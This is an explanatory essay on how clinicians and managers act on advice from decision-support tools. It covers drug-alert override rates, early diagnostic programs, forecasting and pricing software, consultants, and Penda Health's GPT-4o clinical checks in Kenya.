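If a doctor sees 1,000 alerts, of which 100 need action, and follows 70, the override rate is 93%, the same as in the hospitals Bryant and colleagues studied. It would still be 93% whether all or none of those 70 needed action.

| | Doctor picks the right alerts | Doctor picks at random | Doctor picks the wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed alerts heeded | 70 | 7 | 0 |
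| Needless alerts heeded | 0 | 63 | 70 |
| Needed alerts overridden | 30 | 93 | 100 |
| Override rate | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 97% | 90% | 89% |

A perfect doctor would override 90% of alerts, a rate that would look much like those of the three doctors on a hospital dashboard. Checking whether the overrides were appropriate is of limited help, because most of the overridden alerts were needless. The random doctor misses 93 of the 100 dangerous orders, yet 90% of that doctor's overrides are correct. The share of needed alerts heeded does distinguish the three doctors, at 70%, 7% and zero. To calculate it, researchers have to review the alerts that doctors accepted as well as those they overrode.

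Real alerts can be as poor as those in the example. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and most of those overrides were justified.

It is also hard to compare what "appropriate" means across studies. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of drug-interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, so the range probably reflects different criteria or very different alerts at the hospitals rather than careless reviewing. The judgments do seem to reflect real differences in risk, since Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which patients suffered adverse drug events after 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones.

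### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue: clinicians see so many pointless warnings that they dismiss important ones too. Clinicians described something similar in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. They said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Some also said useless alerts tired them less because they had never relied on those alerts.

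The evidence that fatigue causes the overrides is weak. Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Most researchers report the number of alerts or the override rate and leave the reader to assume that a high figure means doctors are fatigued.

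Ray and colleagues explain why that assumption is risky. If doctors had stopped paying attention, they would probably dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. The rates differ a good deal by type, so doctors apparently read enough of an alert to decide whether to follow it. When they dismiss a serious warning, they may have misjudged it, or its design may have hidden how serious it was. In that case, cutting the number of alerts would not help much and could remove warnings that somebody needed.

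Bryant and colleagues tested whether physicians in their hospitals who saw more alerts overrode a larger share of them, as the fatigue theory implies. They found almost no relationship, and the average physician saw only 1.3 alerts a day, so they concluded that fatigue did not seem to contribute to overrides. But the data covered only four days, and doctors who had learned years earlier that most warnings are useless could all override at the same high rate, however many alerts they saw that week.

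A better test would follow the same clinicians for longer. Ray and colleagues propose establishing how often clinicians respond appropriately, then looking for a lasting fall that other causes, such as a busy season, can't explain. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Alert fatigue gives hospitals a reason to switch warnings off, but doing so also has risks. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (2026) mentions a case in which NHS England, which runs the English health service, referred to alert fatigue after somebody had disabled a decision-support system. The system's absence may have contributed to a patient's death from a paracetamol overdose.

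### Programs that doctors had to consult

Doctors rarely consulted diagnostic programs, which, unlike alerts, did not interrupt them. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. The doctor answered a series of questions, and the program applied several hundred if-then rules and could display the rule behind a conclusion. In a 1979 evaluation, infectious-disease experts who did not know who had written each prescription rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for Stanford's own specialists. Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. A session could take half an hour, much of it spent typing in facts already in the patient's paper notes, and the program covered only infections.

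INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered some 500 diseases across internal medicine. In 1982 its developers, Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers, tested it on difficult published cases with a total of 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25, the patients' own doctors 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in print 35. It did nearly as well on these cases as the doctors it would have advised, but entering one case could take more than an hour.

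Miller and Fred Masarie gave a deeper reason for the neglect in a 1990 article on the demise of the "Greek oracle" model. Designers had assumed that a doctor who was stuck would give the computer every fact and wait for a diagnosis. Miller and Masarie objected that the doctor knows far more about the patient than anyone can type in, including which findings to distrust, and should therefore steer the analysis. Miller was criticizing his own earlier work. By then, the Pittsburgh group had turned INTERNIST-I's medical knowledge into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer. A doctor could use it to look up a disease, ask what might explain two odd findings together, or request a full list of possible diagnoses.

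In *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999), Charles Friedman and colleagues measured how such programs affected the diagnoses of doctors who did consult them. They recruited 216 people at three academic medical centres, with equal numbers of senior physicians, residents and final-year students. Each worked through nine difficult cases from real patients, listing possible diagnoses first alone and then with either QMR or a similar program, ILIAD. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards, and students improved the most.

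The improvement of 5.9 percentage points is the share of consultations in which participants added the correct diagnosis to their list, minus the share in which they dropped it. The consultations in which they dropped it are an early example of automation bias. Some of the improvement may not be due to the programs, because participants always worked alone first and could have improved just by thinking about the case again.

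Unlike Friedman's participants, doctors at work do not have to use the software. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (2022), Kouri, Yamada and colleagues estimated that clinicians used the decision support available to them 34.2% of the time. Only 12.4% of otherwise suitable studies reported how often clinicians used it, so the estimate rests on a small part of the research.

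### Trials in which decision support worked

Override rates are based on what doctors clicked, while controlled trials compare the care patients receive with and without decision support. In these trials, decision support usually improves care by a small amount. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, combined 122 trials with more than 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). For prescribing alone, the gain was 4.4 points. In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, so with decision support about 45% would.

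This is compatible with very high override rates. A hospital that shows thousands of warnings can improve care by a few points even if doctors follow only one in ten, as long as those are the useful ones. Many of the trials also studied reminders about vaccinations, tests or record-keeping, which doctors may accept more easily than a warning against a drug they have just chosen.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, of which 58 reported better prescribing. That total overstates the evidence for alerts, because 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs found a benefit, compared with 8 of the 13 randomized trials. Most of the weaker studies compared prescribing before and after the alerts were introduced. Drug-interaction alerts, which clinicians are known to override often, helped in only 5 of the 10 studies that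 tested them separately.

The evidence that patients become healthier is even weaker. In the 30 trials where Kwan and colleagues could check, the share of patients who reached a clinical target, such as controlled blood pressure, rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight studies of adequate quality. The alerts changed prescribing modestly, but the researchers could not detect a reduction in the harmful interactions the alerts were meant to prevent.

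Averages conceal some large successes. In a quarter of Kwan and colleagues' trials the gain was at least 10 points, and in one it was 62. People who design these systems have long wanted to know what the successful ones have in common. Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 trials and found that nearly 70% of the systems improved practice. Four features independently predicted success:

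- the advice appears automatically as part of the clinician's normal work
- it arrives at the time and place of the decision
- it recommends an action instead of only assessing the patient
- a computer generates it

Of the 32 systems with all four, 94% improved practice. For years this was the best evidence that delivery decides whether doctors follow advice.

Later, larger analyses have not confirmed this. In *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013), Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues examined 162 randomized trials. Advice was no more successful when systems gave it automatically, or when they gave it at the time of care. Systems that showed their advice inside the patient record or ordering screen did worse than separate programs. The researchers suspect that a prompt is less effective when it appears among many others, which would also explain the conflict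 with Kawamoto and colleagues, whose trials date from before hospitals had so many alerts.

Making doctors give a reason when they reject the advice is one feature that was associated with success in all three analyses. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems with this requirement had about 11 times the odds of success, although the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 64 because so few systems had it. In Kwan and colleagues' analysis, the requirement was associated with an extra 4.8 points of recommended care. Yet doctors may accept a recommendation just to avoid the extra work. A randomized trial tested an extreme version of the requirement with warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair of drugs in the example above. To get past the alert, a doctor had to either telephone the pharmacist or certify that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia. The alert was very effective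 at stopping the orders, but it also delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it and led doctors to stop warfarin by mistake, and the researchers ended the trial early.

### The baseline and the three views

Much of the overriding happened because the warnings did not apply to the patient. The added-weight view, which attributes the old override rates to the software's narrowness and its inability to argue, is not needed to explain those cases. A plain rule with access to potassium results reached 87.6% acceptance without giving doctors any argument. The view is more plausible where doctors dismissed warnings that deserved action, as with the kidney alerts in Nanji and colleagues' hospital. A fuller explanation might have changed some minds there, although in Kwan and colleagues' analysis, trials that showed supporting information on screen had no better results.

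The history of the diagnostic programs fits the continuity view. MYCIN performed as well as specialists but went unused because consulting it took too long. Chatbots differ most from their predecessors in speed, since a doctor can paste in a note and get an answer within seconds. If doctors neglect chatbots too, proponents of the continuity view would have to attribute it to liability and habit rather than slow data entry.

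Supporters of the delivery view can point to the very large variation in results between trials, but they can't yet explain it. Kwan and colleagues tested 18 features of decision support, including whether the designers had considered workflow or alert fatigue, and these explained almost none of the variation. The researchers still expected AI tools to face the same limit, because even an excellent prediction has to reach the doctor through some kind of alert.

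Without decision support, about 60% of patients in Kwan and colleagues' trials did not receive the recommended care, and the software reduced that share by roughly a tenth. Friedman's participants initially missed the diagnosis in about 60% of cases, and the programs also reduced that share by roughly a tenth. The match is a coincidence, since the tasks have little in common, but both results give a baseline for chatbots. If clinicians follow a chatbot's advice more often than they followed these tools, and the advice is equally accurate, the chatbot should produce a larger reduction.

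## How managers used spreadsheets, forecasting software and consultants

The record is more mixed in business than in hospitals. Planners at manufacturing companies changed most of their software's forecasts, fashion managers followed a pricing tool about half the time, and factory owners adopted nearly half of consultants' recommendations when the consultants stayed to help. Spreadsheets are different because the person taking the advice usually built the spreadsheet.

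### Spreadsheets

Suppose a shop buys lamps for €6 each and sells 1,000 a month at €10, making a profit of €4,000. The owner considers charging €11, guesses that sales would fall by 5%, and enters this in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet shows a profit of €4,750, which looks like advice to raise the price. If the owner guesses 25% instead, the profit is €3,750, which looks like advice not to. The arithmetic is right both times, but the profit figure looks like a finding even though it depends on the owner's guess, the one uncertain number in the calculation.

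What-if analysis means changing an assumption and recalculating. Researchers have asked whether it improves decisions and whether it makes people more confident in them. They cannot measure an override rate or weight of advice, because there is no separate adviser.

Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991), in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, had people schedule production in a simulated factory. What-if analysis improved results for about half the participants and worsened them for the rest. All but one believed it had helped, and these beliefs persisted despite feedback that showed the opposite. Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, found no significant difference in decision quality between what-if analysis and unaided work, though participants rated what-if analysis as significantly more effective. The researchers attribute this to an illusion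 of control, in which people who have tried many scenarios feel more in control of an outcome that is just as uncertain as before.

Other experiments only partly support this. In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, participants managed a company's liquid assets for 24 periods, half of them with a what-if tool. The tool generally made no significant difference to performance or confidence. But the worst-performing quarter of participants with the tool were more confident than the worst-performing quarter without it, and the same was true of the best-performing quarters. *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* found that people with higher expectations of success were more satisfied and less inclined to think further before deciding, though inflated expectations made no difference to how well they decided.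 The experiments agree fairly well that what-if analysis does not improve the average decision, but they agree less on whether it raises confidence. They are also decades old and used simulated tasks.

Spreadsheets also contain plain mistakes. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who has collected audits of spreadsheets in actual use, starts from the finding that people make errors at a rate of about 2% to 5% in complex mental tasks. If each formula independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a sheet with 100 formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. By Panko's weighted average of audits published since 1995, 94% of spreadsheets contained errors. A separate review of a dozen studies found 46%, and auditors don't find every error, so the true figure is uncertain. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* warns against applying error rates from laboratory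 experiments to working spreadsheets, because the conditions differ. A count of faulty sheets also doesn't show how many of the faults would have changed a decision.

In the best-known case, people relied on the result of a spreadsheet that others had built. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the work when arguing for cuts to public spending. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, got the working spreadsheet from Reinhart and Rogoff. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) recalculated the average as growth of 2.2%. One formula had averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out five countries. The critics put the effect of this error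 at 0.3 percentage points (quoted in AlterNet, 2014).

The slip explains only a small part of the 2.3-point gap. Most of the rest came from which years Reinhart and Rogoff included and from their decision to count each country equally, however many years of high debt it had. They conceded the spreadsheet error but disputed the other two criticisms, according to CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique*. Rogoff's *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* (2013) accuses the critics of misrepresentation and of ignoring the pair's later work. As with the lamp shop, the result depended mainly on assumptions that the spreadsheet's builders had chosen, and a minister who quoted the figure did not see them. It is hard to say how much the figure influenced politicians, because many who cited it already favoured spending cuts.

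### Forecasting software

Forecasting software calculates an initial forecast at the start of each week or month, before anyone has offered an opinion. It often uses an average that gives more weight to recent sales. People from forecasting, sales, marketing and production then meet, discuss what they know about promotions, customers or the weather, and agree on a final figure.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain and compared them with actual sales. The companies were a food manufacturer, a pharmaceutical manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), reports that planners changed 92% of the software's forecasts at the food company, 63% at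 the pharmaceutical company and 61% at the maker of cleaning products. At the retailer they changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The pooled figure is 19%, far below the manufacturers' rates, because the retailer supplied most of the data.

The retailer's forecasters probably changed few of the software's forecasts because they lacked time, so the low rate of changes does not show that they trusted it. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) point out in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that the retailer had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. The software did not deserve much trust, because the retailer would have had smaller errors on average by assuming that each week's sales would equal the previous week's.

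Whether an adjustment helped depended mainly on its direction. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that planners changed.

| | Software's forecast | After the planners' change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% |

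The averages make raised forecasts look worse than they typically were. At the manufacturers, the median error fell slightly when planners raised a forecast, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad increases accounted for most of the loss in average accuracy. About a third of the time, planners raised the forecast when they should have lowered it or left it alone. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, especially about promotions, and the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales. Promotions that took effect later than expected could have produced the same pattern, but the team found no evidence that timing was the cause.

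The retailer's figures are partly unfair to its staff. Fildes and Goodwin looked into the errors and found that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand, rather than the most likely sales. They called this number a forecast too. If the software predicted 500 units and a forecaster entered 550 to allow a safety margin, the records would show a correction to the software's forecast even if the forecaster thought 500 was right.

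Large changes to a forecast tended to improve its accuracy, and small ones often harmed it. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because planners who might have to defend a large change to senior managers make one only when they have good information. Many of the small changes seemed meant to show that the planners were still doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, and approve later ones with little scrutiny once they are tired. Planners also had a ready explanation for almost every movement in a sales graph, including random ones, and the statistical forecast came with no competing explanation.

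Overall, the changes reduced the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 points. The figures in the working paper imply that the reduction would have been about 9 points across the same forecasts if planners had made no upward changes. Planners might not have learned this from experience. The working paper cites a laboratory study by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful changes even though the screen showed that the changes were costing them money. In a survey, 69% of companies claimed to record why they changed forecasts, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

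Although planners changed 92% of the software's forecasts, the software still influenced the final figures. At the manufacturers, the median increase was 20% of the software's figure and the median reduction was 14%, so many final forecasts stayed fairly close to it. Fildes and colleagues also tested whether the final forecasts made good use of the information available at the time. They found that all three manufacturers had given the software's figure too much weight, despite changing it so often. The planners' weight of advice is unknown because they saw the software's figure before writing down their own.

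### Price and stock recommendations

Newer tools recommend an action as well as predicting sales. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, introduced one for its end-of-season sales, when a manager for each country decides every week how far to cut hundreds of prices. Managers had followed a rule of thumb, cutting a price if the remaining stock would not otherwise sell out before the sale ended. The new software forecast demand and looked for the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if some clothes went unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so it expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

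Zara's managers followed its pricing software less often than the company had hoped. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, report that in the winter 2010 sale, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the recommended prices, and managers of franchise countries followed 46.4%. When managers departed from a recommendation, they more often set a lower price, typically by cutting one that the software would have left unchanged. They were also more likely to depart from the recommendations when stock was selling slowly, as the old rule of thumb would suggest. This strongly supports the continuity view, because the managers kept an old habit despite having a better tool, a financial reason to use it and a successful pilot.

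But a change to the screen weakened the habit. Zara first added the revenue figure that the software was trying to maximize, which had no significant effect on how often managers followed it. It later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether the figure was good or bad. After both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, although the method for calculating prices had stayed the same. (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca note that some of the following may not be influence at all, because a manager might have chosen the recommended price anyway.)

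Measuring whether overrides help a company requires blocking some of them at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at an American car parts retailer. Software flagged slow-selling parts for removal from the shelves, and the retailer's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and the software's in others, chosen at random. Following the buyers' decisions reduced profit by 5.77%.

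For products new to the market, however, the buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from, but buyers talk to manufacturers, who already know how the part is selling because they supply the car dealers that do warranty repairs. The overrides caused an overall loss because most of the parts were old. Buyers were right that they had information the software lacked, but they had it for only a small share of the products and overrode the software across the whole range.

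Pressure from other people can also lead managers to override software. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers describe another set of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode 48% of the software's recommendations in one product category, and about four in five of those overrides (38% of all decisions) were probably mistakes. According to the managers, the independent owners of some stores were more careful with cash and saw the software as a sales ploy. Managers overrode it no more often for these stores, but 37% of their overrides there reduced what the store would stock, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. These reductions were worse decisions on average, since many of the rejected parts would probably have sold. In many cases the managers were accommodating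 a store owner, though someone who only counted overrides might conclude that they distrusted the software.

The override rate also depends on what happens if the manager does nothing. At Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, an algorithm sets prices and managers can change them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that managers' changes accounted for about 7% of daily prices. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. An average product category there has about 39,000 products, so managers can look closely at only a few, and the algorithm's price applies to the rest. Hotel managers also receive many price recommendations but have to enter each change themselves. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, from the University of Salzburg, reports that the number of recommendations made it difficult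 for them to adjust prices. A manager who does nothing therefore counts as following the algorithm at Zalando but as ignoring it at the hotel.

Zalando also blocked some of its managers' changes at random in two experiments. In the first, with 32,000 products, it blocked only changes that a formula predicted would do badly, and profit rose. In the second, with 650,000 products, it blocked all changes. Revenue fell, but profit did not change significantly, because the gains from the managers' good changes had been about equal to the losses from their bad ones. Like the car-parts buyers, the managers had useful knowledge that a company would lose by forbidding all overrides.

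### Consultants

Consultants are the hardest of the chatbot's predecessors to study because clients choose when to hire them, often keep their reports secret, and might have improved without them. Bloom and colleagues avoided these problems by giving free consulting to textile firms in India. They paid a leading international consulting firm to work in some of the plants of 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai, each with about 270 employees.

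The consultants assessed each plant against 38 standard management practices, such as monitoring quality defects every day. Every plant in the experiment, including the control group, received a month of analysis and a set of recommendations. A randomly chosen group also had consultants on site for four more months to help carry them out. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that use of the practices rose by 38 percentage points in the plants that had this help and by 12 points in the control plants. Average use did not change in more than a hundred other plants in the area.

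These figures give something like an adherence rate. The plants with help went from using 25% of the practices to 60% by the end of the original study, so they adopted nearly half of those they had lacked. The plants with recommendations alone went from 28% to 40%, and adopted about one-sixth. That share is no larger than the share of drug-interaction alerts that doctors accept, which is about a fifth, even though the owners had just received a detailed report from a famous firm. The comparison is loose, because adopting a management practice is far more work than changing a prescription.

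The four months gave the consultants time to persuade people, so better delivery may not be the only reason for the difference. Many of the firms' directors were sceptical at first. The consultants often began with the easiest changes to quality and inventory, in one part of the factory, and moved on to harder ones once the directors could see results. They gained influence partly because clients could see that they were right. The firms' executives also copied practices to plants where the consultants never worked, which suggests that the executives were convinced rather than simply giving in.

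Compared with the control plants, the plants that received help raised output by 9.4% and productivity (output for a given amount of labour, materials and capital) by 16.6%. The researchers estimate that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling. In *Does Management Matter?*, the original report of the experiment, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues conclude that firms had failed to adopt these profitable practices mainly because they lacked information. That explanation does not easily fit the control plants, which also received the information but mostly did not act on it. Perhaps the directors did not believe it until they saw the effects on their own looms.

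When the team returned in 2017, the plants that had received help were using 46% of the practices and the control plants 32%. The plants that had received help had lost 40% of their gain, and the control plants had lost 66% of theirs. Plants were more likely to drop a practice if the plant manager had changed, if the directors were busy, or if few other firms used it. These details are less certain than the main result because there were only 17 firms, all in one industry.

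Consultants mostly work for large companies in rich countries, where clients already have basic management practices. Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, used Belgian tax records of transactions between businesses to identify the clients of the ten largest strategy consultancies from 2002 to 2023. Compared with similar firms that did not hire consultants, new clients had 3.6% higher labour productivity on average over the next five years. However, the firms chose to hire consultants, and some may have been about to reorganize anyway. The records also include what clients paid but not the advice they received, so they can't be used to measure how much of it clients followed.

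The new clients spent about €600,000 on average in the first year, and paying for advice may itself lead people to give it more weight. In *Do We Listen to Advice Just Because We Paid for It?* (2008), Francesca Gino had people answer quiz questions using advice that was either free or paid for with their own money. They gave more weight to the advice they had paid for, although it was no better. One explanation is that ignoring it would have meant admitting they had wasted the money. (Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that four later papers involved research misconduct, which Gino denies. The 2008 paper is not one of the four.) The finding would help explain why a board listens to a consulting firm after ignoring the same suggestion from its own staff. It can't explain the results in India, where the firms paid nothing. Any effect of price should lead people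 to give less weight to advice from chatbots, which are cheap or free.

### Hiring consultants to approve a decision

Some critics doubt that consultants' advice changes decisions. In their account, executives who have already decided to close a plant or merge two departments hire a consulting firm to recommend it. The report reassures the board, makes it harder for staff to object and gives the executives someone to blame if things go wrong. The historian Christopher McKenna traces part of the demand for consultants to company directors who wanted an outside opinion on file in case shareholders sued them.

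If executives hire consultants to justify decisions they have already made, the usual measures of advice-taking don't capture the consultants' influence. The adherence rate is 100% because the company does everything the consultants recommend, but the weight of advice is zero because the executive who hired them has not changed the original plan. The report instead influences board members and employees, who did not ask for it and may not know that the conclusion came first.

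Direct evidence that executives hire consultants to legitimize decisions they have already made is scarce, since few would admit to it. Bijnens and colleagues treat this as one of three views of consulting. The other two are that consultants transfer useful knowledge and that they shift money from workers to owners or managers. Their results count against the last view, because wages at client firms rose by 2.7% and workers' share of income did not fall. The results do much less to test legitimation, because a report that helps executives carry out a sensible reorganization against internal resistance could raise productivity even if it gave them no new ideas. Bijnens and colleagues think several of these effects can occur in the same project.

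The Indian experiment shows that consultants can change what managers do. The directors there started out sceptical and ended up changing how they ran their plants. This does not refute the critics, though, because the researchers approached the firms, so the design left out firms that seek out consultants to justify an existing plan. It is still unknown how often paying clients want consultants to change what managers do.

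### Choosing a comparison

Before chatbots, managers overrode some business tools heavily and followed others closely. If managers acted on half of a chatbot's recommendations, the chatbot would have more influence than consultants' written recommendations had in India, about as much as Zara's pricing software, and far less than Zalando's algorithm, whose prices stand 93% of the time. A company could report the same result as a breakthrough or a disappointment, depending on which tool it chose for comparison. Saying that managers give chatbot advice "more weight than before" therefore means little unless the writer names the earlier tool and explains what happened with it when the manager did nothing.

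The right comparison also depends on the question. A planner who asks a chatbot for next month's sales is using it as forecasting software, so the planners in Fildes and colleagues' companies are a fair benchmark. A director who asks how to run a factory better gets something closer to the recommendations the Indian control plants received. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions about its recommendations, but it does not spend four months on the factory floor. The conversation alone should raise adoption well above one-sixth if the added-weight view is right, but not if the delivery view is.

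Managers who ask a chatbot to work through a plan they already favour are doing something like what-if analysis. The main risk is that they keep the same plan but become more confident in it, which a measure of how much they change their plans would miss. A spreadsheet could raise their confidence in this way using only their own numbers, and a chatbot can also give them reasons for the plan.

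## What happened when language models replaced or joined clinical alerts

Penda Health is probably the best place to compare rules with language models. Korom and colleagues tested their tool at this chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. From 2019 to 2025, Penda added three kinds of decision support to its electronic records: rule-based reminders, then a language model that clinicians could consult by clicking a button, and finally a language model that interrupted them when it detected a serious problem. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who are not doctors but diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and a one-year internship. They treat patients of every age for almost any complaint.

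### Rule-based reminders

Penda's first system used decision trees, fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next step. The trees produced reminders during visits for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work at Penda, report that adherence to clinical guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within 12 months.

If the reminders caused most of that rise, they had far more influence than the average drug alert. But the 40% is a national figure, so Penda's own clinics may have started higher, and the company was running other programmes to improve care at the same time. The reminders also covered only a small part of the work. Clinicians still took incomplete histories and made wrong diagnoses in the many situations that had no rule.

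### A button for consulting a language model

In February 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult. A clinician who clicked it chose one of several kinds of feedback, and the software sent the patient's notes, without identifying details, to an OpenAI model. The reply appeared in a text box, and the clinician could use or ignore it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-4, while a review of sessions from July 2024 onwards identifies it as GPT-4o, and both models are now several generations old.

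Clinicians used the button in 4% of visits at first and in 47% eight months later. Korom and colleagues put its use at about 60%, perhaps because they counted later months. Kouri and colleagues estimated that clinicians used earlier kinds of decision support about a third of the time. Penda needed repeated training sessions and help from colleagues to achieve the increase. Use also differed between clinics with the same software. In September 2024, it was 80.6% at one clinic and 40.7% at another.

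Obong’o and colleagues interviewed staff about when they used AI Consult. Some used it for many tasks, while others saved it for complicated or ambiguous cases, or used it occasionally to confirm a decision. Staff often didn't ask for advice on cases that looked familiar. The researchers suspect that overconfidence kept some clinicians from asking when the advice would have helped, which is the usual weakness of on-request advice.

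Clinicians also preferred short answers. The original feedback ran to several paragraphs. After complaints that this was too long for a busy clinic, Penda offered a version of at most one paragraph. Clinicians chose the short version in 61% of requests and the full one in 15%.

### How clinicians used the advice they had asked for

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had requested GPT-4o's full reply. The panel judged that 99% of the replies agreed with local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the visits, made minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%.

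Much of this inaction was harmless, because the panel found no safety concern in most of the clinicians' original notes. The panel did find a safety concern in 547 visits, most often an unsuitable drug or a possible serious diagnosis the clinician had not considered. After reading the advice, clinicians removed or reduced the risk in 118 of these visits (22%). In another 362, they kept the risky plan despite the model's helpful guidance.

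The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 replies, and clinicians adopted 67 of them (58%) at least partly. If these figures are taken at face value, clinicians were more than twice as likely to follow potentially harmful advice as good advice.

The comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. The researchers re-examined the 37 replies that the panel had marked as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already entered. A clinician could therefore "adopt" this kind of harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice meant changing the plan. One reviewer also accounted for 10 of the 37. False reassurance is still dangerous and can lead to automation bias, but the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o talked clinicians out of correct decisions.

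The model's mistakes may also have led clinicians to ignore its good advice. Some clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the model recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya, or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Agweyu and colleagues think such errors, though uncommon, reduced clinicians' trust in the tool even when it was right.

### Warnings that appeared without a request

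In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that ran in the background. Whenever a clinician filled in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moved on, the software sent the notes to GPT-4o. The model returned a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. A green tick meant no concerns. Yellow meant moderate concerns and appeared as a bell that the clinician could click or ignore. Red meant a safety problem and opened a box that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, much like an interruptive drug alert.

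Small design choices affected whether clinicians could work with Penda's tool. The first version had no green tick to show that a check had found no problems, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. In testing, acknowledging one red warning could set off another check of half-finished notes, which produced a series of irrelevant pop-ups. The model also gave too many red warnings about gaps in patients' histories. The gaps were real, but filling all of them would have required clinicians to take notes very differently, so Penda told the model to be more lenient.

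### The "left in red" rate

To see whether clinicians acted on red warnings, Penda measured the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the final check was still red for at least one part of the visit. For example, if a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, acknowledges the red warning and keeps the antibiotic, the visit is left in red. If the clinician removes the antibiotic, the software checks the notes again and the colour will probably change to yellow or green.

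Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so Penda could see how often clinicians fixed problems without a warning. In this group, the share of visits in red still fell from 45% to 50% at the start to about 40% at the end. If Penda had only counted accepted alerts, it would have credited the warnings with corrections that clinicians were going to make anyway.

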